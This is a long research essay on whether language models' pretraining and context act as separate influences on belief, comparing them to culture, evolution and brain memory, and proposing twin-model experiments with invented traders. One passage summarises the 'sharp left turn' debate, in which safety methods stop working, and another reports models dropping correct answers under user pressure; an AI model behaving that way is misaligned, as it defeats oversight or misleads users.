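The Greenland hunters who tried out a rudder on their kayaks were copying a man known for his skill, whereas pretraining rewards a model equally for predicting a swindler's letter and a doctor's advice. Developers can filter the text or repeat the better parts, but the model plays no part in that choice, so selection, one of the two things a cultural ratchet needs, has to come from outside the model.

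One commenter on Quintin Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) gave an example of what learners lose when they don't choose what to read or how long to spend on it. Someone with a week to think of a good AI experiment could read randomly chosen papers and textbooks at exactly one second per word, or could follow promising leads, stop to think, and reread the confusing parts. The second plan would clearly produce more. Another commenter replied that, for the models of the time, predicting a huge amount of text was still the most efficient way to learn. Both could be right, because inefficient reading matters less when plenty of unread text remains.

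It seems feasible for a language model to choose its own training sources. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents trained by trial and error readily learn to follow a more knowledgeable agent through a maze, and that they can apply this learning to unfamiliar experts and surroundings. A language model could likewise track which sources have been reliable and train more on those. But its judgement of reliability would depend on what it already believed. A model with a bad prior might choose sources that confirmed it, just as distrustful people may avoid the interactions that would prove them wrong.

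### One set of weights for every copy

People's brains differ, but copies of a model normally run on the same weights, so their mistakes are more alike than people's. Suppose nine people each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right 90% of the time. If nine copies of a model are equally accurate but always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their answers vary at random and their contexts differ.

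People aren't fully independent either. Guilbeault and colleagues discuss "twin" papers, in which researchers working separately make nearly the same discovery at nearly the same time. A map of the field's publications partly predicts these twins, which suggests that a shared culture leads different people to the same ideas. Copies of one model are an extreme case, and they probably overlook the same ideas too.

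Shared weights also have a great advantage, because a single round of training can teach every copy at once. People have no equivalent.

This difference is the easiest to remove, though doing so costs money. Developers can pretrain several models on different text or give each copy its own adapter. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe how variety helped AlphaStar, a program that played the strategy game StarCraft II. It trained against several pools of opponents that each forced it to learn particular strategies, and it came to rival champion players. Farrell and colleagues suggest having models with different perspectives debate one another, partly to counteract the flattening of culture.

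### Where private experience goes

Someone who finds a better way to mend a net can show a neighbour, but an agent's discovery normally stays in the context where it arose unless it is saved elsewhere or used to train the model.

This contrast is easy to exaggerate, because most of what people learn is lost when they die, and agents can write notes for each other. But agents can share what they learn only through channels that someone has built, whereas people talk to each other without anyone arranging it.

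Some machine discoveries do enter shared human knowledge, but through people. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Human players have studied its games and revised their own theories. Millière and Buckner argue that for a cultural ratchet, recognising what is new about a solution and explaining it so that others can build on it is as necessary as the discovery itself. They suspected that the model designs of the time might not be capable of this.

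Developers could remove the difference by giving all agents a shared memory or by regularly training the weights on agents' records. Earlier experiments show that short notes lose observations and that careless training spreads mistakes. Many users would also not want other people's agents to learn from their conversations.

### Do models only transmit?

Farrell and colleagues compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others know, rather than to intelligent agents. A market price summarizes the knowledge of many buyers and sellers but leaves out nearly all the detail, and a model does something similar with text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the knowledge of thousands of earlier applicants. Intelligent agents are different because they act on a changing world, revise their ideas as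 evidence comes in, and think up new goals. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do this, but in 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from it.

*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) contrasts models with children. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu makes the strong claim that models can summarise conventional wisdom but can't change or improve on it as a young child can. According to Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task*, if birds were the only things that flew, a model asked to design a flying machine would never come up with an aeroplane.

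Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues provide perhaps the best argument for a limit of this kind. In their example, a program trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which showed that particles can behave like waves, could not predict the result because the data did not exist yet. Imitating other agents would not help either, since a learner can copy only behaviour that already exists.

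Discoveries in mathematics contradict the strong claim. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes short programs, another program scores them, and the best programs go back into the model's context for it to improve. They tried it on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

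AlphaEvolve, a related system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

The models probably used known techniques, as mathematicians do. A defender of the strong claim could argue that the models only recombined techniques from papers they had read, and so count their results as "transmission". But if that word covers a result that nobody had found before, it also covers most human discoveries and no longer distinguishes models from people.

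A better objection is that people chose the problems and wrote the programs that scored the attempts, so selection again came from outside the model. The results also became shared knowledge because people published them. The models therefore weren't running a ratchet by themselves, although this doesn't make the ideas themselves human.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject. Another commenter on Pope's essay argued that a system can improve on its own only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Both results meet this condition, because checking a set of points or a way of multiplying is much easier than finding one. Beliefs about whom to trust often don't meet it. Mathematical results follow from the axioms, so they need no new observations. They therefore don't refute the double-slit argument, or Gopnik's view, reported by Big Think, that AI needs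 to experiment on the real world. But the double-slit argument is about models cut off from new data, and an agent that can run an experiment and read the result is not cut off.

The broader view of models as a cultural technology doesn't depend on the strong claim. *AI as Social Technology*, an essay that builds on Farrell and colleagues' work, rejects the idea that large models are becoming agents with motives of their own. That rejection may still be right, since a mathematical discovery isn't evidence of such motives. Shalizi (2025) describes language models as a new form of information retrieval, which is harder to defend because nobody had written down FunSearch's set of 512 points for a model to retrieve.

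### Pretraining as evolution

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, instead compared pretraining to evolution, calling it a crude version of the process in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A zebra can run within minutes of being born, so evolution must have built much of that skill into its brain. A network starts with random weights, so pretraining has to give it the abilities an animal is born with. Karpathy distinguished these abilities from the facts a model learns during pretraining, and suggested that models may rely too much on the facts.

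Comparing pretraining to evolution explains why a model needs so much more text than a child needs speech. But evolution doesn't give a newborn any history or case law, while pretraining gives a model the results of centuries of human thought. Pretraining therefore seems to combine the roles of evolution and upbringing. Leibo and colleagues deliberately accept this mixture. Their simulated people start out as competent members of a society, so the researchers can leave open how much of that competence is innate. A pretrained model's prior thus combines a learner's own bias with the culture she receives, which Griffiths and Kalish keep separate in their chains of learners.

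Pope's essay criticises the use of evolution to predict how AI will develop. Some researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly become far more general and the methods that kept it safe stop working, because humans overtook other animals so quickly. Pope replies that this happened for reasons specific to evolution. The animals of one generation take billions of learning steps between them, but when they die, everything they learned is lost and only a slight change in inherited traits remains. When people began to pass on what they had learned, a great deal of learning that would have been lost suddenly became useful. AI training already draws on human culture, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump again.

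One weakness is that animals also pass on some of what they learn. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues list traditions among birds and whales that spread by imitation and can last for generations, including songs, migration routes and ways of finding food. People differ in that they keep improving what they inherit, but it is less clear why that began or whether something similar could happen in AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* also objects to Pope's conclusion that forecasters should therefore stop citing evolution altogether, arguing that understanding one development in human history is a poor reason to discard the whole comparison.

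A commenter on Pope's essay also replied that AI may have a second jump ahead, because human progress sped up again with the scientific revolution, long after culture began. Once a model understands enough to tell good reasoning from bad and build on it reliably, everything it has read could suddenly become more useful. The commenter presented this as an intuition, without evidence, but it shows that already having culture doesn't rule out a later jump.

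Pope's description of animals also fits deployed agents well. An agent may learn a great deal in one session, but it loses nearly all of it when the context ends. Models inherit human culture but have hardly any of their own. If developers found a reliable way to pass on what agents learn, much of the learning now wasted would become useful, as it did for people. The failed attempts by Mirtaheri and colleagues and the limited success of Tiwari and colleagues suggest that moving such learning into the weights is harder than a participant in the same discussion believed, who thought it was usually fairly straightforward.

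### Cortex and hippocampus

Leibo and colleagues compare a model's weights to the cortex and its context to the hippocampus. The comparison comes from complementary learning systems theory, which holds that a brain needs two systems to learn new things quickly without overwriting what it already knows. They use this theory to explain two kinds of norm. A person can state an explicit norm, such as a law, and has to recall it to apply it. An implicit norm, such as lowering one's voice indoors, is stored in the cortex through repetition, and people follow it automatically.

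There is evidence that language models can predict most of the explainable variation in activity in the brain's language network, and that models better at predicting the next word also predict this activity better. This suggests a similarity between how models and people process language. It doesn't show that people split slow and fast learning as models do between weights and context, because a brain could predict words without that split.

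Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, recommend comparing what memory systems do rather than their anatomy. Brains and models both have to take in new information without losing the old. But a part of a model isn't an artificial hippocampus just because it retrieves information. A person's memory of an event includes where it happened and how it felt, and a model has never lived through an event. Fast learning also differs in what it changes. Some neurons in and around the hippocampus start responding to a new pairing of a person and a place after only a few exposures, whereas reading a new fact in context doesn't change a model's weights.

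The brain comparison and the cultural one can both be true, because the first concerns how a learner stores knowledge and the second concerns where that knowledge came from. A child learns culture gradually through experience, such as conversations, whereas a model learns it during pretraining, before it has any experience of its own.

### What each comparison predicts

All these comparisons fit the observation that a model starts with knowledge and changes its behaviour when it reads something new. For each comparison, the table gives a prediction that doesn't follow from the others.

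| Comparison | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Culture and personal experience | Knowledge builds up across agents only if they copy selectively and retain what works | Zhuang's models got worse without peer checking |
| Cultural technology, strong form | Models add nothing to the common stock that people haven't already discovered | FunSearch's and AlphaEvolve's results contradict it |
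| Biological evolution | A model could lose most of its facts and still learn well from context | Raventós and colleagues' networks learned new rules better when they hadn't memorised the old ones |
| Cortex and hippocampus | A norm or habit trained into the weights is more robust than one supplied in context | Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents went back to checking their work when training also changed their weights |

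The cultural and evolutionary comparisons differ most in what they predict about the role of factual knowledge. If pretraining works mainly like culture, a model stripped of its knowledge about people would make much less useful first guesses about a stranger. If it works mainly like evolution, the model would guess badly at first but learn about the stranger as quickly as before. The regression networks fit the evolutionary prediction, but they never had facts about people, and a language model may need such facts to understand the evidence.

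## Which experiments would show whether the two effects are separate?

To find out whether pretraining and context have separate effects, researchers would have to vary both the breadth of pretraining and the contents of an agent's memory. No published study seems to have done this in full, though several have done parts of it.

### Three tests of separation

1. The two effects add up in log odds. When models with different starting beliefs read the same evidence, the log odds of each should change by the same amount.
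2. Belief returns to its baseline. An agent that reads records and then loses them should answer as it did before it read them.
3. Each effect can change alone. One intervention should change the starting belief and leave the response to evidence as it was, and another should do the opposite.

Clearing the memory is the easiest test to run and usually the least informative. If the weights are fixed and the context is empty again, the model has the same input as at the start, so its answers can differ only by chance. A lasting difference would mean that something had survived, such as a note the researchers overlooked, an adapter trained on the records, or a partner in the game who still remembers the last round. The test is more useful for agents that consolidate, because it measures how much of a belief has moved into the weights. Researchers would have to delete the records rather than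 tell the agent to disregard them, because that instruction could itself change the agent's answers. The models that Park, Lim and Choi studied often gave up a correct answer when a user withdrew one of several reasons for it.

Part of the third test is also trivial, since new notes can't change an answer that a model gives without notes. The open question is whether training can change the starting belief without changing the response to evidence, or the reverse. When Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned only the feed-forward layers, the models knew more without documents and were harder to mislead, so both effects seemed to change. But a stronger prior alone could explain both results. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 95% and another gives it 80%, and both read misleading text that lowers the log odds of that answer by 2. The first model falls to 72% and still favors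 the right answer, while the second falls to 35%, even though the text moved both by the same amount in log odds.

### Why probabilities can mislead

The same arithmetic can make one model look like a faster learner than another. Evidence worth 2 units of log odds raises a 1% belief to about 7% and a 10% belief to about 45%. In probabilities, the first model moved 6 points and the second 35. In log odds, both moved by 2, so the gap between them stayed at 2.4. A researcher who compared probabilities would conclude that pretraining had made the second model better at using evidence, when the two models differed only in where they started.

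But log odds magnify small errors near 0% and 100%. A change from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 units. Random answers also distort results near these extremes. If a model picks "yes" or "no" at random 2% of the time, its measured probability can never fall below 1%. A true belief of 0.1% would look like 1.1%, and evidence that shifted the log odds by 2 units would appear to shift them by less than half a unit. Researchers would therefore need questions that keep most probabilities well away from the extremes, and an estimate of how often each model answers at random.

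### A proposed experiment

One proposal is to pretrain twin models at three levels of breadth, on text from 10, 100 or 1,000 communities. Each model would train on the same number of tokens with the same amount of computation, so adding communities would mean less text from each. If the total were 10 billion tokens, the narrowest model would train on 1 billion per community and the broadest on 10 million. An extra set of models, with the same amount of text per community at every level of breadth, would show whether any difference came from having less text per community rather than from the added breadth.

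Every model would also be trained on the same few thousand documents about two invented kinds of trader. Tovins repay 99% of their loans and brasks repay 81%, and one trader in fifty is a tovin. From these figures we can calculate the correct starting belief and how much each loan should change it. A model that had learned them perfectly would start with log odds of −3.89 that a new trader is a tovin. Each repaid loan is 1.22 times as likely from a tovin, so it adds 0.20 to the log odds. Each unpaid loan is 19 times as likely from a brask, so it subtracts 2.94. The claims about these traders would be the same whatever broader text a model was trained on, though that text could still change what the model expects of borrowers in general.

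For the third test, researchers would make small edits to the documents. If the edited documents made one trader in ten a tovin, the starting log odds should rise by 1.69 and the weight of each loan should stay the same. If they instead had brasks repay only 66% of their loans, each repaid loan should count twice as much and the starting belief should stay the same. Each edit requires more pretraining, so researchers might make the edits at only one level of breadth.

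After pretraining, each model would read 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 records of repaid loans by a new trader, then give the probability that the trader is a tovin. A tovin has a 28% chance of repaying 128 loans in a row, so even the longest sequence is plausible. A model that gave every loan full weight would put the probability above 50% after 20 loans and close to 100% long before 128. The longer sequences are meant for models that give later loans less weight.

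The records would reach the model through its memory, which would also hold records of other traders. It would come in four versions:

- real, with the loans listed under the right names
- shuffled, with the same loans but the names mixed up, so that the length and tone stay the same and the evidence about the new trader is lost
- borrowed, with another agent's records of the same trader, labelled as such
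- empty

Comparing real with shuffled memory shows whether a model responds to the evidence or just to a long list of repayments. Comparing real with borrowed memory shows whether it gives its own experience more weight than someone else's, which is a basic question about cultural learning.

All the agents would get the same records. If they made their own loans instead, an agent that started out trusting would lend more and so gather more evidence, as people do in the model of Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales. A second round in which the agents chose whom to lend to could measure that effect.

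For small models, the compute required would be considerable but not prohibitive. The main comparison needs 15 pretraining runs, with five copies at each level of breadth, and Uzunoglu and colleagues have already pretrained models of up to 750 million weights on 10 billion tokens each. But models that small may be poor at learning from context, so a null result from them would be weak evidence about larger ones.

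### Fitting the curves

For each level of breadth, researchers would fit

log odds = a + g·N<sup>1−α</sup>.

This is the formula that Bigelow and colleagues used, without the steering term. The starting belief is a, the weight of the first record is g, and α determines how quickly the weight declines for later records. The empty-memory condition measures a directly. If the effects of breadth and evidence are separate, a may differ between the twins, but g and α should not.

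The fit needs the whole curve. A tempting shortcut is to compare how many records each model needs to reach even odds, which Bigelow and colleagues calculate as

N* = (−a/g)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>.

Suppose α is 0.5 for two models. One starts at −2 with g = 0.5. The other starts lower, at −3, but learns faster, with g = 0.75. Both reach even odds after 16 records, so they would look identical on this measure. But after 4 records the first is at 27% and the second at 18%, and after 64 records they are at 88% and 95%.

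The values of g and α are also hard to estimate separately. A curve with g = 0.5 and α = 0.5 stays within 0.2 units of one with g = 0.4 and α = 0.45 up to 128 records. Researchers should therefore test whether g and α jointly differ between levels of breadth, and give less weight to either value alone. A good check would be to fit g and α on the narrowest and broadest models, measure a for the middle ones with an empty memory, and predict the rest of their curves. If only a depends on breadth, the predictions should be accurate.

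To show that g is the same, researchers have to decide in advance how small a difference they would ignore, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Failing to find a difference would not be enough. Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) used this kind of test to check that *Shachi*, their framework for simulations with language-model agents, reproduced earlier results, with 30 runs for each of three tasks.

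The sample size is the number of models the researchers pretrain. Asking one model a thousand questions measures that model precisely, but it gives only one observation of the effect of its training text. Stevanović similarly uses repeated runs of one prompt in his own language-model experiment to describe the model rather than to run a formal test.

| What happens as breadth increases | What it would mean |
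|---|---|
| Only a changes | Breadth changes the starting belief and leaves the response to records alone |
| Only g or α changes | Breadth changes how models learn, and a test with an empty memory would miss it |
| a changes, and so does g or α | Breadth can't change one effect alone, though edits to the trader documents might |
| Nothing changes by more than the chosen margin | Breadth of this kind has little effect over the range tested |
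| The curve fits badly at every level | Models don't weigh records in this way, so a and g have no clear meaning |
| Shuffled records work as well as real ones | Models respond to the length or tone of the memory, whatever its evidence |

### Controls

Lin (2025) describes several of the necessary controls in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, a methods guide for psychologists. Lin recommends using test items that were not in the training data, which is why words like "tovin" are invented. Even an invented word can have associations because it resembles real ones, so the two names should be swapped in half of the models. Lin also recommends varying the wording and order of the questions and comparing several kinds of model. In one study Lin describes, GPT-4 reproduced known personality differences between Americans and South Koreans but GPT-3.5 did not, so a result from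 a single model may not generalise.

The order of the records needs care. One unpaid loan should cancel about 15 repaid ones wherever it comes in the list. If a model reacts much more strongly to an unpaid loan at the end, it is giving less weight to older records, as the models in Gupta and colleagues' coin experiments did, and the fitted α would partly measure that effect.

Differences in general ability are harder to remove. Researchers could compare versions of the twins that score equally on unrelated tests, but they would have to stop training the stronger models early, so the amount of text would no longer be equal. Ideally, they would make both comparisons. If g still differs when the models are equally able, ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

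Researchers should fit the curves before post-training and again after giving every model the same post-training, because the ranking of the models changed between these two stages in Tice and colleagues' experiment. The five copies at each level of breadth should be trained on the same documents, but in different orders and from different random starting weights. A difference between levels would count as an effect of breadth only if it were clearly larger than the differences between copies at the same level.

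### Measuring the whole prior

A single starting probability doesn't show how firmly a model holds it. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths measured whole distributions of belief in GPT-4 with the chain method that Yan, Zhu and Zhu used to study trust. In one task, the model sees a man's current age and predicts how long he will live. A program then picks a random age between 1 and that prediction, and the model makes a new prediction for a man of that age. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps each. Predictions of lifespan settled after 2 steps, and predictions of a film's earnings settled after 11.

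GPT-4's beliefs about coin flips settled into a U shape, with most of the probability on coins that nearly always land on heads or nearly always on tails. A U-shaped prior can have the same average as one concentrated around 50% but lead to very different learning. After a single head, the average of a typical U-shaped prior equivalent to one observation would rise from 50% to 75%, while that of a concentrated prior equivalent to 20 observations would rise only to 52%. In the fitted curves, the model with the U-shaped prior would seem to have a much larger g, although the two models differ only in their priors.

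The same ambiguity arose with Raventós and colleagues' networks, where it was hard to tell from their first guesses how they would learn. Researchers could resolve it by eliciting each twin's full prior and calculating how an ideal learner with that prior would respond to the records. Only the difference between the twins that their priors didn't explain would be a difference in how they use context.

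The method is not fully reliable. Zhu and Griffiths tested it by predicting GPT-4's other causal judgements from the elicited priors. For causes that produce an effect, the typical error was 0.19 with the elicited prior and 0.21 with a flat prior. For causes that prevent an effect, the elicited prior did slightly worse on this measure, at 0.27 against 0.26. As with the trust priors, the method also works only if the model updates roughly like a Bayesian. In the proposed experiment, the elicited prior should at least agree with the model's answers when its memory is empty.

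### Moving memories between tasks

Kuroki and colleagues have already varied agents' memories while keeping the model's weights fixed. They placed agents running on GPT-4o-mini in either a simulated social network or a simulated economy, then tested them for cognitive biases with their memories intact and compared them with agents that started fresh. Memories of the social network increased the agents' preference for immediate rewards and their favouritism towards their own group. Memories of the economy made the agents value things more highly because they owned them, and made them less averse to losses.

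Since the weights were the same, the memories must have caused the differences, though it is less clear what in the memories did so. Kuroki and colleagues suggest, for example, that agents on the social network had learned to value quick reactions. But they ran the experiment only three times and had no shuffled memories for comparison, so the style of the text alone might have caused the differences. A fuller experiment would add that comparison, clear the memories afterwards to see whether the biases disappeared, and repeat everything with a twin model.

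Another of their simulations shows why researchers need every combination of conditions. Agents traded shares around the American tariff announcement of April 2025. For a chemical company, they placed 0.99 buy orders per sell order when they had no news, 0.51 when their instructions included a headline about the coming tariffs, and 0.62 when they also had a summary of research on tariffs in memory. The summary seems to have weakened their reaction to the headline. But no agents had the summary without the headline, so the simulation can't show whether the two effects add. On its own, a summary of research on how tariffs hurt share prices might well have made them sell.

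### One quantity in the weights, another in the context

Bigelow and colleagues found that steering usually worked in only one or a few layers of a model, and they left open how and where a model works out the strength of evidence. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, studied transformers small enough to answer a simple version of this question. They trained them on sequences of symbols in which each new symbol depends on one of the last few. A table π gives the probability that one symbol leads to another. It is the same for every sequence, so training can store it in the weights. The chance λ<sub>g</sub> that the new symbol depends on the one g places back differs from sequence to sequence, so the network has to infer it from the context. The probability that the next symbol is j is

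λ<sub>1</sub>π(last symbol, j) + λ<sub>2</sub>π(second-last symbol, j) + …

Suppose A leads to B 80% of the time, C leads to B 20% of the time, and the sequence runs C, A, B. If A and C were equally likely to be the symbol that mattered, there is an 80% chance that B came from A, the symbol just before it. D'Angelo and Flammarion showed that a three-layer transformer can estimate the λs from many small inferences like this. The first layer makes the inferences, the second averages them over the sequence, and the third uses the averages to weight the most recent symbols. Networks they trained from scratch behaved very similarly, and the first layer learned a close match to the true table. These networks' predictions were nearly optimal for short sequences but fell short of optimal for long ones.

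The network stores the table and the λs in different places, but their effects are not separate. If the table had A leading to B 60% of the time and C 40%, the same three symbols would be weaker evidence, changing the log odds by 0.41 instead of 1.39. Changing the weights would therefore change what the network learns from its context. So evidence that a model stores two things in different places doesn't show that their effects are separate.

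Researchers could try the third test on these networks first, which would take less compute than pretraining a language model for it. They could train one set with a different table, which should change the weight of the evidence. They could train another set on sequences that usually depend on the last symbol, which should mainly change the network's first guess about a new sequence.

### Why old-text models are not ready-made twins

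Models trained only on old text already exist, but *Time Machine Experiments* concludes that no available modern model differs from a historical one in its cutoff date alone. The paper's own experiment, which compares the historical model talkie with GPT-5.5, has this problem. In the experiment, 240 people in the United States and Britain talked to one of the two models and tried to predict its moral judgements. People tend to believe that society was more moral a century ago. On a seven-point scale, this perceived decline shrank by 0.87 points among people who used talkie and by 0.08 among those who used GPT-5.5.

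The age of talkie's training text may explain the difference. But the two models also differ in style, ability, answer length and how readily they refuse requests, so the researchers attribute the effect only to all these differences together. Talkie's modern twin is a better comparison, but its training text still differs from talkie's in subject and quality.

In principle, researchers could build a closer pair by choosing modern text with the same proportions of books, newspapers and patents as the old corpus and adding artificial scanning errors to it. The content would still differ, because people in 1930 believed different things. Such a pair would be useful for studying how the beliefs of a period affect a model, but it would not isolate the effect of breadth.

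### Why instructions can't replace retraining

Telling one model to behave as if it had a different past would be far cheaper. Stevanović did this with Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o. He asked them to forecast average American inflation for 2021, either as an economist who had worked since the early 1970s or as one who had started in the mid-2000s. He gave both personas the same data, using what was available in January, April, July or October of that year. With the January data, the experienced persona forecast 3.87% and the young one 2.42%, a gap of 1.45 points. The gap was 1.70 points in April and 0.38 in October, which looks like two priors converging as evidence builds up.

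Much of that convergence is arithmetic, because by October both personas had the actual figures for January to September and could disagree only about the last three months of the year. Their forecasts for those months still differed by about 1.5 points, as much as in January.

The models' training data also covered the inflation of 2021. Stevanović assumes that this information affected both personas equally and so cancels out of the gap. He acknowledges that it might not, because the experienced persona's instructions mention the oil embargo and the inflation of the 1970s, which later commentary on 2021 often discusses too. In support of his assumption, a persona with no career history always gave forecasts between those of the other two. But even if the assumption is right, the experiment can't test whether the two effects are separate, because the persona and the data were both in the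 context and the weights never changed.

Telling a model to forget is no more reliable. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, instructed three models to act as if their knowledge ended on a certain date. On the hardest questions, which depended on later events without naming them, the models gave the right answer for that date between 39% and 62% of the time with this instruction alone. Asking them first to restate the cutoff, to recall relevant facts with their dates, or to do both raised the best results to between 59% and 71%. Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4o's score from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because it brought in the later events.

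The models did better when the question named the event. Asai and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B whether 900 historical events had ever happened, with cutoffs up to nine years before each event. The plain instruction worked 72% of the time, and the best combination of prompts worked 89.5% of the time. Indirect questions matter more for an experiment on priors, though, because a starting belief about whether strangers repay loans draws on many facts that no question names.

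Even if a model's answers followed a persona or cutoff instruction perfectly, the withheld facts would still be in its weights. It would judge the strength of new evidence using everything it had learned, including those facts. Personas and cutoff instructions therefore can't replace models with different pretraining, but they are useful for studying how context changes behaviour and could be an extra condition in the proposed experiment.

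### A chain of agents

The last part of the proposal is to test whether the beliefs of agents that learn from each other over many generations drift towards the prior from pretraining or settle on what the evidence supports. Researchers could run two chains, each made up of copies of one twin, and have every agent estimate how many strangers repay a loan.

Suppose one twin's prior averages 30% and the other's 70%, each prior counts for as much as two observations, and 90% of strangers actually repay. The table shows what ideal Bayesian learners would believe on average after ten generations. In the first two versions, the founders believe the true figure, and each agent passes on eight made-up loans that match its belief. In the third, there is no founding belief, and each agent passes on every real loan it or its predecessors saw.

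| What each agent passes on | New real loans per agent | Chain with the 30% prior | Chain with the 70% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight made-up examples | 0 | 36% | 72% |
| Eight made-up examples | 8 | 78% | 86% |
| The full record | 8 | 89% | 90% |

The first version is the method for eliciting priors, and its chains should end near each twin's own prior. If they don't, the agents are not updating as the theory assumes, and the other two versions become hard to interpret. In the second version, the chains should stay 8 points apart however long they run, and in the third, the difference should almost disappear.

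Real agents that write short notes will probably do worse than this, as the agents in Liu's chains did. Adding a single agent that sees all 80 real loans would show how much the handovers reduce performance and whether the chain could meet Cook's criterion for accumulation.

After ten generations, researchers could replace the agents in the 30% chain with copies of the other twin and leave the inherited text unchanged. In the version with no real loans, the average belief should rise from 36% to about 53% within three generations as the influence of the new weights grows. In the version that passes on the full record, the swap should change the average belief by about one percentage point.
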